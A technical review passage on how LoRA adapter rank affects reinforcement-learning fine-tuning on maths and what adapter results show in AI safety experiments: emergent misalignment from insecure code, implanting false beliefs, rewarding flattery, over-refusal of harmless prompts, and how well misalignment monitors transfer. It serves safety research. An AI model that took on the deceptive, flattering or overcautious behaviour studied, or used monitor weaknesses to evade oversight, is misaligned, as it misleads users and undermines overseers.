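Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far an adapter's weights can drift from those of full fine-tuning when the learning rate is small. The bound is lowest when the rows of $A$ are perpendicular and have length 1, as in LoRA-RLPO. In that case, it is the same for every rank below the width of the matrix, so researchers can't use it to determine what rank a task needs.

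### Failure at high rank on Qwen3-8B

In *Structure Over Scale*, low ranks did best. The study trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, those with a difficulty of at least 8.5 out of 10. Each run made one pass through the problems. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 and then decayed, and it was the same at every rank. The results were:

| Rank | Accuracy | Effective rank of the update |
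|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

A rank-256 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can, so too little capacity did not cause the failures at ranks 128 and 256.

The effective rank comes from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the trained update. If $p_i$ is each direction's share of the total squared size, then

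$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

An update split equally between two directions has an effective rank of 2. If one direction holds 99% of the total, the effective rank is 1.06.

High-rank adapters used only a small part of their nominal rank, but this doesn't explain why they failed. The rank-256 adapter failed even though its effective rank was higher than that of the rank-64 adapter, which succeeded. Low effective rank is also not harmful in itself, since rank 1 did as well as any higher rank.

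### Batch size and group size

Small batches give noisy updates, so the study tested whether larger ones would rescue the high ranks. They made the results worse:

| Method | Batch 64 (674 steps) | Batch 128 (337 steps) | Batch 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adapter, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| Standard adapter, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Standard adapter, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
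| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

A second seed gave nearly the same scores for rank 64: 73.8%, 8.6% and 4.2%.

The step counts show that batch size here means the number of answers. At eight answers per problem, a batch of 64 covers only eight problems. Each doubling of the batch also halved the number of steps, and the learning rate stayed the same, so the test can't separate the effects of less noise and less training.

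Changing the number of answers per problem didn't prevent the high ranks from collapsing either. Rank 256 scored 2.3% with four or eight answers and 6.6% with 16, while rank 8 scored between 75.0% and 78.7%.

*Structure Over Scale* calls the failure "rank collapse", but at batch size 256 the reward for ranks 64 and above stayed near its starting level for the whole run, so these adapters never began to learn. Rank 8 was still improving when its run ended, which suggests that it mainly needed more steps. The high ranks may have needed more steps or a higher learning rate, or a lower rate if their training was unstable. The study tested neither explanation and acknowledges that tuning each rank separately could change the result.

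In the same study, a QuanTA run on MATH with a constant learning rate improved until about step 200, but its reward then fell to nearly zero by step 280. A decaying learning rate prevented this collapse.

### QuanTA and the spread between seeds

QuanTA builds its update by combining several small tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers) instead of two thin matrices. It can treat a vector of 4,096 numbers as a 16 × 16 × 16 block and apply a separate 16 × 16 matrix to each dimension. Three identity matrices of that size combine into the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, so 768 numbers can describe a full-rank change. The version in the table uses larger tensors and has 35.3 million trainable parameters, fewer than a rank-16 standard adapter.

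QuanTA's lead at batch size 256 is large, but its lead at batch size 64 disappears when the study repeats the runs with other seeds:

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 64.5% | 73.2 ± 7.6 |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 76.6% | 62.5% | 74.4 ± 10.9 |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 76.2% | 65.2% | 75.1 ± 9.6 |

All three methods did much worse with seed 44, possibly because of how accuracy was measured. At batch size 256, the reported accuracies equal the final training rewards. At batch size 64, most accuracies match multiples of 1/256, as they would if each came from the last 256 answers. Those answers would cover only 32 problems, and the seed might determine which ones. Chance could then easily explain a 6-point difference between ranks 1 and 64, but not a fall from 73.1% to 4.7%.

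Full fine-tuning also did unusually badly on problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, scoring 1.35%, while a rank-16 adapter scored 9.95% and DoRA 11.04%. The learning rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning. The study lists a single rate for its maths runs, 0.00001, which is ten times the rate Hugging Face used for full fine-tuning.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B can't show whether adapters match full fine-tuning, because the study did not try full fine-tuning on this model. On the hard DeepMath problems, the best standard adapter scored 2.7% and the best QuanTA adapter 3.9%. Results for a third model, Apertus 8B, were equally low. *Structure Over Scale* suggests that Qwen3 benefits more from QuanTA because it had more than twice as much pretraining data, but the other two models may instead have received too few rewards to learn from. On the easier MATH dataset, a rank-16 adapter on Llama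 averaged 30.2%, so adapters can work on this model when the problems are easy enough.

### High ranks on small models

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, each for up to 24 hours on one GPU. They compared adapter ranks of 8, 64 and 256 over about 300 steps of GRPO on 7,000 reasoning problems. Rank 256 produced the highest training rewards on DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it also helped Llama-3.2-1B. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, performance fell sharply at rank 256, while lower ranks left it mostly unchanged.

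Khan and colleagues suggest that general models can use the extra capacity, but that noisy updates damage models already specialized in maths or reasoning. DeepScaleR doesn't fit this division well. Its developers had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning on maths, yet its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. Part of this gain may come from learning to finish sooner, since its answers averaged about 3,150 tokens at the start, close to the training limit of 3,584.

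The final scores for two other models are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B scored within 0.1 points of their original results on all nine measures across three competition tests. If training had changed the models, their sampled answers would rarely produce scores this close to the original ones, so the final test may have used the original weights by mistake.

The pattern across ranks fits a learning rate that was too low for some combinations of model and rank and too high for others. Khan and colleagues used one learning rate and one value of $\alpha$ throughout, ran a single seed, and had too little memory for full fine-tuning. They note that a lower learning rate might have prevented the failures.

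### Comparing the studies

The table compares these studies with earlier ones that found little or no effect of rank, and with the experiments in which higher ranks learned faster. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Study | Model | Task | Learning-rate tuning | Schedule and steps | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K and MATH | Sweep at each rank | Constant | – | Rank 1 matches full fine-tuning |
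| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepMath, harder than MATH | Sweep for each setting | Constant | – | All ranks match full fine-tuning |
| Gernitis | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH | Several rates for both methods | 100 steps | 3 | No consistent effect of rank |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B reasoning model | Mixed maths, tested on competitions | None | – | – | No trend from rank 4 to 64 |
| kalomaze | 4B and 7B Qwen models | Unscrambling text and maths | No sweep at each rank | 100 steps for unscrambling | – | Higher ranks learn faster |
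| Yin and colleagues | 1.5B reasoning model | Maths, tested on competitions | One rate for all methods | Constant, 1,024 steps | 1 | Rank 1 does not improve |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B reasoning model | Same training problems | One rate for all initializations | Constant or decaying, 500 steps | Several | PiSSA collapses |
| Khan and colleagues | Five models up to 1.5B | Mixed reasoning problems | One rate | About 300 steps | 1 | Rank 256 helps some models and harms others |
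| *Structure Over Scale* | Qwen3-8B base | Hardest DeepMath problems | One rate | Decaying, 674 steps | 1, or 2 for key ranks | Ranks 128 and 256 fail |

The studies that disagree about the effect of rank differ most clearly in whether they tuned the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab and Gernitis tuned it and found that rank made no consistent difference, while the studies with the largest effects of rank used one rate for all ranks. Using a single rate could explain why rank 1 did badly for Yin and colleagues, and why rank 256 helped some of the small models and harmed others.

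This explanation accounts less well for the Qwen3-8B result. High ranks worked when Thinking Machines Lab trained the same model on problems from the same collection. Both studies set $\alpha$ to 32 and divided it by the rank, which should make the best learning rate almost independent of rank, so it is unclear why a rate that works at rank 64 would fail at rank 128. The harder problems, the small number of problems per batch and the short run may all have contributed, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

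The starting model may also matter. The base version of Qwen3-8B went from almost no correct answers to nearly 80%, but much of that improvement may have come from learning to give a complete answer in the required format, for which a rank-1 adapter could be enough. The reasoning model that Yin and colleagues trained could already do this, so further improvement may need more capacity. The runs by kalomaze support this idea, because the gaps between ranks were larger on a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's examples. *Tina* does not support it, although its experiments on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model did not include rank 1.

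Two experiments would resolve most of the disagreement. The first is to repeat the comparison by Yin and colleagues at rank 1, rank 16 and full fine-tuning, with a separate learning-rate sweep and several seeds for each. If rank 1 still brought no improvement, the case for an expressivity floor would be much stronger. The second is to train Qwen3-8B at ranks 128 and 256 with learning rates above and below 0.00001, and for more steps. Success with a higher rate or a longer run would mean that the original adapters had learned too slowly, while success only with a lower rate would mean that their training had been unstable.

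## What adapter results can show in safety training experiments

AI safety researchers often give a model a harmful trait on purpose, to study how the trait arises and whether later training removes it. They call the result a model organism, and many build it with adapters because these take fewer computing resources to train. If an adapter produces a trait, the trait can arise in that model, but full fine-tuning on the same data may produce it more often, less often or hardly at all. If an adapter fails to instil or remove a trait, the adapter itself may be the reason.

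Studies disagree about whether an adapter's rank changes how widely a harmful trait spreads. Nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning, so researchers can infer little about experiments with safety rewards from the close match between adapters and full fine-tuning in maths.

### Four kinds of experiment

What an adapter has to do depends on the experiment:

| Experiment | Example | What the adapter has to learn | Likely reason for failure |
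|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a behavior | Reward a model for passing tests by any means | Which of its own answers earn rewards | The behavior never occurs, so it never earns a reward |
| Imitating a behavior | Train on insecure code or on refusals | What the examples have in common | The adapter generalizes differently from full fine-tuning |
| Implanting facts | Train on synthetic documents that present a false claim as true | The claims, and perhaps some of the wording | Too little capacity, or damage to other knowledge |
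| Training a trait out | Train a misaligned model on good answers | A change that cancels or suppresses the trait | The adapter cannot reach the weights that matter |

Researchers can train a trait out with either rewards or examples, and the difficulty may depend on how the trait got there. If a rank-1 adapter produced the trait and was then merged into the weights, another rank-1 adapter on the same matrices can undo the change exactly by learning the same update with the opposite sign. If full fine-tuning produced the trait, an exact reversal could need hundreds of directions in each matrix. A low-rank adapter might still suppress the behavior in another way, but it isn't guaranteed to.

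### Illustration: 320,000 rewarded episodes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B learns to flatter users when flattery is rewarded. Training uses 10,000 prompts with 32 answers each, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, so the rewards supply at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter can store about 5.2 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the rewards would fill at most about 6% of it.

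A grader that scores flattery from 0 to 10 could supply up to $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits per answer, or 1.1 million bits in all, which is only 21% of the adapter's capacity. If the model does not learn to flatter, lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. A good first check is how often the model flatters before training, because if it never does, the scores give it no information about flattery, whatever the adapter's rank.

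This estimate does not establish whether a rank-1 adapter can express the necessary change, or what else the model will learn. For example, one model might flatter only in the situations it was trained on, while another with the same reward might become dishonest in general.

### Illustration: 20 million tokens of documents

Suppose the researcher writes 40,000 synthetic documents of 500 tokens each to implant ten false claims in the same model. At 1 bit per token, these 20 million tokens have a description length of 20 million bits, almost four times the 5.2 million bits that a rank-1 adapter can store. A rank-4 adapter could store 21 million bits, which is just enough.

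But the model can learn the ten claims without memorizing the documents, since most of the other information in them is about wording. If each claim takes 1,000 bits to state in full, all ten take 10,000 bits, or 0.2% of the rank-1 adapter's capacity.

The capacity figure is also uncertain, because it comes from adapters that saw the same random data hundreds of times. If a single pass stored only 0.2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter would hold about half a million bits. That is still 50 times the information in the claims, but only 1/38 of the information in the documents. The comparison of 20 million bits with 5 million is therefore a reason to test higher ranks, but it doesn't predict that rank 1 will fail. Spare capacity also doesn't protect the model's other knowledge, as the rank-1 adapters that learned ten facts showed.

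### Emergent misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Much of the evidence on rank and safety concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. Some of the models' answers to unrelated questions became hostile to humans or deceptive.

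The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed this setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training on risky financial advice. They also tried rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. Misalignment rose sharply in both cases, so producing it requires neither high rank nor many adapters.

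A change this small probably works because the model already has most of what the trait requires. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this idea in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers as a "persona" direction. When they added this direction to the activations of another model that shared only the same pretraining, 2.8% of its answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

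### The FAR.AI rank sweep

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), at the research organization FAR.AI, proposed that if low-rank training works by amplifying a persona the model already has, higher ranks might produce less misalignment because they leave room to learn the narrow task itself. He predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because very small adapters could not learn much.

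To test the prediction, Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and fell again at higher ranks.

This matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making money quickly and one about the model's wish. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where it should have disappeared if limited capacity were the only cause.

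Two features of the method could have produced part of the decline. Above rank 192, Cundy compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to fit them into memory, so the five highest ranks differed from the others in precision as well as rank. Models with lower loss also tended to answer in code, which the judge usually marked as incoherent. Answers marked incoherent could not count as misaligned, even if the model would have given a misaligned answer in prose. Cundy also had too little memory for full fine-tuning, so the sweep doesn't compare adapters with it.

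### Less misalignment at higher ranks

Drake and Eberstadt had enough memory to add full fine-tuning. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B instead of the coding version, using the same insecure code. With 800 answers at each rank, the results in percent were:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
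| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

Misalignment falls even among prose answers, so a shift toward writing code does not explain the trend. Rank 1 produced the most misalignment, which contradicts Cundy's prediction.

In further runs with four seeds, rank-32 adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning at three learning rates and for one to three epochs. Misaligned answers never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose answers, so one badly chosen learning rate does not explain why full fine-tuning produced so little misalignment.

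The trend across adapter ranks is less certain because the adapters, like those in the runs by kalomaze, used the scaling $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. If $\alpha$ stayed the same, larger early steps at higher ranks may explain part of the decline.

Adapters and full fine-tuning also changed the model's activations differently. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the overall shift in activations and the persona direction. A positive cosine means that training moved the model toward the persona. The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona even when it trained on secure code, so the insecure examples did not cause the reversal. No adapter produced a negative cosine, which suggests that full fine-tuning is not simply equivalent to an adapter with a very high rank.

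The amount of misalignment also depends on model size and training data. On Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% of its answers misaligned. They argue that insecure code does not openly express harm, so a model with enough trainable parameters can learn it as a separate skill. Medical advice that openly recommends dangerous actions is closer to general misalignment, and full fine-tuning on it also causes misalignment more broadly.

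### More misalignment at higher ranks

The opposite trend appears in Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on datasets that included insecure code and harmful medical advice. Among answers that were coherent and not refusals or code, the misaligned share in percent was:

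| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Average | 7 | 23 | 29 |

Each combination of model, dataset and adapter rank had only one run. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, with three seeds, made 17–37% of answers misaligned. On the misinformation data, Qwen gave misaligned answers 12–18% of the time with rank-16 adapters and 28–34% of the time with full fine-tuning.

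The rank-4 adapters may have learned less. The main experiments trained on 1,000 examples for two epochs and adapted only the query and value matrices, which usually works poorly. The rank comparison seems to have kept these settings, so the low ranks may have needed more steps or a higher learning rate. Someone who tested only rank 4 on Qwen would have found no misaligned answers and could have concluded that the model resists this kind of training.

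### Whether rank is an ordinary hyperparameter

Some researchers who fine-tune many models regard adapter rank as an ordinary hyperparameter. They expect it to affect how fast training loss falls, and perhaps how training loss relates to test loss, but not the model's general character. If they are right, two models with the same training loss should be about equally misaligned, even if their ranks differ.

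The results for the four smaller models fit this view, provided the low-rank adapters had higher training loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some further support. They used different learning schedules to look for alternative solutions to one narrow training task, and found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. However, changing the schedule does not directly test the effect of rank.

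The 32-billion-parameter results are harder to reconcile with it. Adapters produced about ten times as much misalignment as full fine-tuning on the same data, and no learning rate or training length that Drake and Eberstadt tried for full fine-tuning closed the gap. This is evidence that the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning can change how a model generalizes, at least for one model family and one dataset. Cundy's sweep also supports this for high ranks, but too weakly to count as a replication.

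A reasonable default is to treat an adapter's rank as an ordinary hyperparameter when predicting whether a model will learn the training task, but not when predicting what else it will learn.

### Refusals and prompt classification

For some safety behaviors, a rank-1 adapter is enough by every measure Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek had produced these models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on examples from R1, a process that can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

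Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept their reasoning close to the original level on maths, science and programming tests. Of the ranks compared on the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

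This was supervised training on refusals, which are short and similar to each other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing needs only a change along a few directions, while reasoning depends on many. They analyze a simple linear model of the trade-off and find that

$$\text{loss of the original ability} \propto \frac{\text{rank beyond what the new task needs}}{\text{dimension of the original ability}}$$

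Under this theory, unnecessary rank does little harm to an ability that uses many directions and more harm to a simpler one. In line with this, adapters no longer gave a good trade-off when an instruction-following model was trained to refuse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety only with harmful requests and left out attempts to trick the model. A model that also refused innocent requests because they sound dangerous could have scored just as well.

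*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows that a test in which an adapter matches full fine-tuning can be misleading. With tuned learning rates, a rank-16 adapter and full fine-tuning classified prompts about equally well on one of the study's two 400-million-parameter models. But models trained with either method flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while an 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions, with no training on the task, flagged 2–3%. The study also found this match on only one classification task and at one rank, so it doesn't show what rank a harder safety behavior needs.

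### Training a trait out

Adapters can remove emergent misalignment that adapters produced. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained an adapter on one dataset to misalign a model, then trained the model on good answers from each of the 12. Training on most of the datasets brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever task had caused it.

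The data also affects how easily a trait appears to go away. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and part of the apparent cure came from this difference. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

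A trait that came from a low-rank change may be unusually easy for an adapter to remove, as the example of the merged adapter illustrates. These results therefore do not show that an adapter can remove a trait with a different origin. A stronger test would instil the same trait in one model with a low-rank change and in another with full fine-tuning, then try to remove it from both with the same adapter.

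### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

An adapter and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used singular value decomposition to compare weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the singular vectors with the largest singular values nearly unchanged, while training with adapters introduced some new ones among them.

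Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions. A direction $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the directions of the original matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. This may seem impossible, since the original directions together span the whole space. But a direction that mixes 4,096 original directions equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

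In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on maths had none, and fully fine-tuned models almost never did. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions and forgot more than adapters with $\alpha = 2r$, although both did equally well on the trained task. Thinking Machines Lab also kept $\alpha$ fixed, at 32, so its high-rank adapters could also have intruder dimensions and forget more, without any sign of it in the loss curves.

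Intruder dimensions are closely linked to forgetting. In a learning-rate sweep on RoBERTa, a small language model for classification, their number had a rank correlation of 0.97 with loss on the original training data. To test whether they cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the largest intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W' = W_{\text{trained}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top$$

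Here $u$ and $v$ are the intruder's output and input directions and $\sigma$ is its singular value. Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. In a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, $\lambda = 0.3$ undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to the intruders.

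Adapters usually cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but this advantage can disappear. At high learning rates, RoBERTa adapters with many intruder dimensions forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Every task added new intruder dimensions, and the lowest-rank adapters lost earlier skills fastest.

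Many safety experiments use one stage of training to instil a trait and another to remove it. If the researcher merges an adapter after each stage, the final model may have lost the trait through general forgetting. Testing unrelated abilities before and after the removal stage would help detect this. Forgetting can also look like misalignment, because a model that has lost part of its refusal training may comply with harmful requests without acquiring a new harmful tendency.

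The experiments on intruder dimensions used supervised training, and the tests on sequences of tasks used only RoBERTa. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning with adapters creates as many intruder dimensions as supervised training does.

### Readable traces in activations

Model organisms may also be easier to detect than models that acquire the same trait in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had emergent misalignment.

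The method runs the original and trained models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training topic, then averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. The researchers interpreted this difference by translating it into related words and by adding it to the trained model's activations while the model generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the related words included "culinary". When the difference was added, the model responded to a request for a joke with text about a baking method.

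An AI agent with access to these results was more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models. Neither agent saw the training data.

This probably happens because all the training examples share a topic, so the model learns to favor that topic everywhere. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the bias, but sometimes the model then learned the intended facts less well.

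This finding is about narrow training data, and full fine-tuning on the same data might leave similar traces. It still matters for adapter experiments because many model organisms combine a narrow dataset with a low-rank adapter. An interpretability tool that finds the hidden trait in such a model may be detecting the narrow topic or an intruder dimension. The tool could succeed much less often on a model that learned the trait during broad training.

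### Transferring an interpretability tool

Nghiem and colleagues measured how well one such tool transfers from adapters to full fine-tuning. Their monitor tracks a model's activations during training along seven directions, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and uses them to predict how misaligned the model has become. They calibrated it on adapter runs. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in adapter runs on new datasets, but about 22% with full fine-tuning.

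Full fine-tuning and adapter training moved activations in almost the same direction on the dangerous datasets, with a cosine of at least 0.91. The shift reached its final size within 10 steps under full fine-tuning but kept growing for about 60 with adapters. Lowering the alarm threshold reduced the share of missed checkpoints to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the true labels from the fully fine-tuned models to find the right threshold. So a direction found in an adapter-trained model may well exist in a fully fine-tuned one, but any threshold or timing must be recalibrated.

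Patterns inside the adapter can be less reliable. Turner and colleagues reported that the direction of the adapter's vectors turned suddenly as the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn when they first misaligned their model, but not in the later stages of training, so the turn did not consistently track behavior.

### What follows from a result

If a rank-1 adapter makes a model deceptive, then a deceptive model exists close to the original weights. Full fine-tuning could represent the same weights, since merging the adapter only changes the model's existing matrices. But full fine-tuning might not reach them in practice, and the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B showed almost no misalignment. A researcher can therefore report that the trait is possible and that this data and training method produced it, but the rate at which it occurs applies only to that method.

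A negative result needs more careful interpretation than a positive one. Suppose a reward for hiding errors has no effect on a model trained with an adapter. The model may never have hidden an error during training, the learning rate may have been too low, or the adapter may have been unable to express the change. The researcher can conclude that the reward does not produce the behavior only after ruling out these explanations. Similarly, if safety training with an adapter fails to remove a trait, the trait may resist that kind of training in general, or only the low-rank version of it.

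Good results on maths do not show that adapters match full fine-tuning on safety rewards. Maths experiments measure how many problems a model solves, but safety experiments often examine what a model learns beyond the rewarded behavior, and two models that earn the same reward can behave differently elsewhere. Safety rewards also often come from a learned grader, which the main maths experiments did not use.

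The closest evidence comes from on-policy distillation, which Askin and colleagues ran with harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher. The student became misaligned, more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. This shows that a model trained with an adapter can acquire a harmful trait from feedback on its own outputs. But a teacher's scores are a much denser signal than one reward per answer, and the experiment did not include full fine-tuning.

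### Checks for an adapter experiment

Four checks address most of the alternative explanations:

- **Rank sweep.** Train at ranks far apart, such as 1, 16 and 128. If the trait gets stronger with rank, the low-rank adapters may have learned too little. If it gets weaker, the limit on rank may be helping to cause it.
- **Learning-rate sweep.** Tune the rate separately at each rank, so that a change in step size does not look like an effect of rank.
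- **Matched training loss.** Compare checkpoints that have the same training loss, or the same average reward in reinforcement learning. A difference in behavior that remains is evidence that rank affects generalization and not just speed.
- **Full fine-tuning on a smaller model.** At 16 bytes per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model needs 48 GB before activations, so it may fit on one 80 GB GPU. Train an adapter on the same small model for comparison.

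The small control can miss an effect that appears only in larger models. In the insecure-code experiments, rank had a large effect at 32 billion parameters and none at 7 or 14 billion. If the trait does not appear in the small model with an adapter either, the control gives no information about the larger one.

Comparing methods at the same loss can also mislead, because loss averages over many tokens unrelated to the trait. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing settings by accuracy on the trained task. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data and found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. Comparing two methods after one epoch could therefore give a different result from comparing them at the same accuracy.

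Researchers should also read some of the answers. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one of the models replied to harmful requests with single letters, and an automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Judges can also disagree about coherent answers, so researchers should check a small difference between ranks with more than one judge.

A control dataset shows whether harmful content caused a change in the model's behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs 12 of its 13 harmful datasets with harmless answers to the same prompts, and trains on both with the same rank-32 adapter settings and seed. The controls produced almost no misalignment, so the adapter and prompts alone did not cause it.

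Finally, measuring rare traits requires large samples. Asking eight questions 50 times each gives 400 answers, and a model that is misaligned 2% of the time will produce about eight bad ones. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 2,300 answers from each model. This figure assumes independent answers, but repeating eight questions many times mostly measures how the model responds to those eight. Using more questions and several training runs per rank would make the comparison much more informative.
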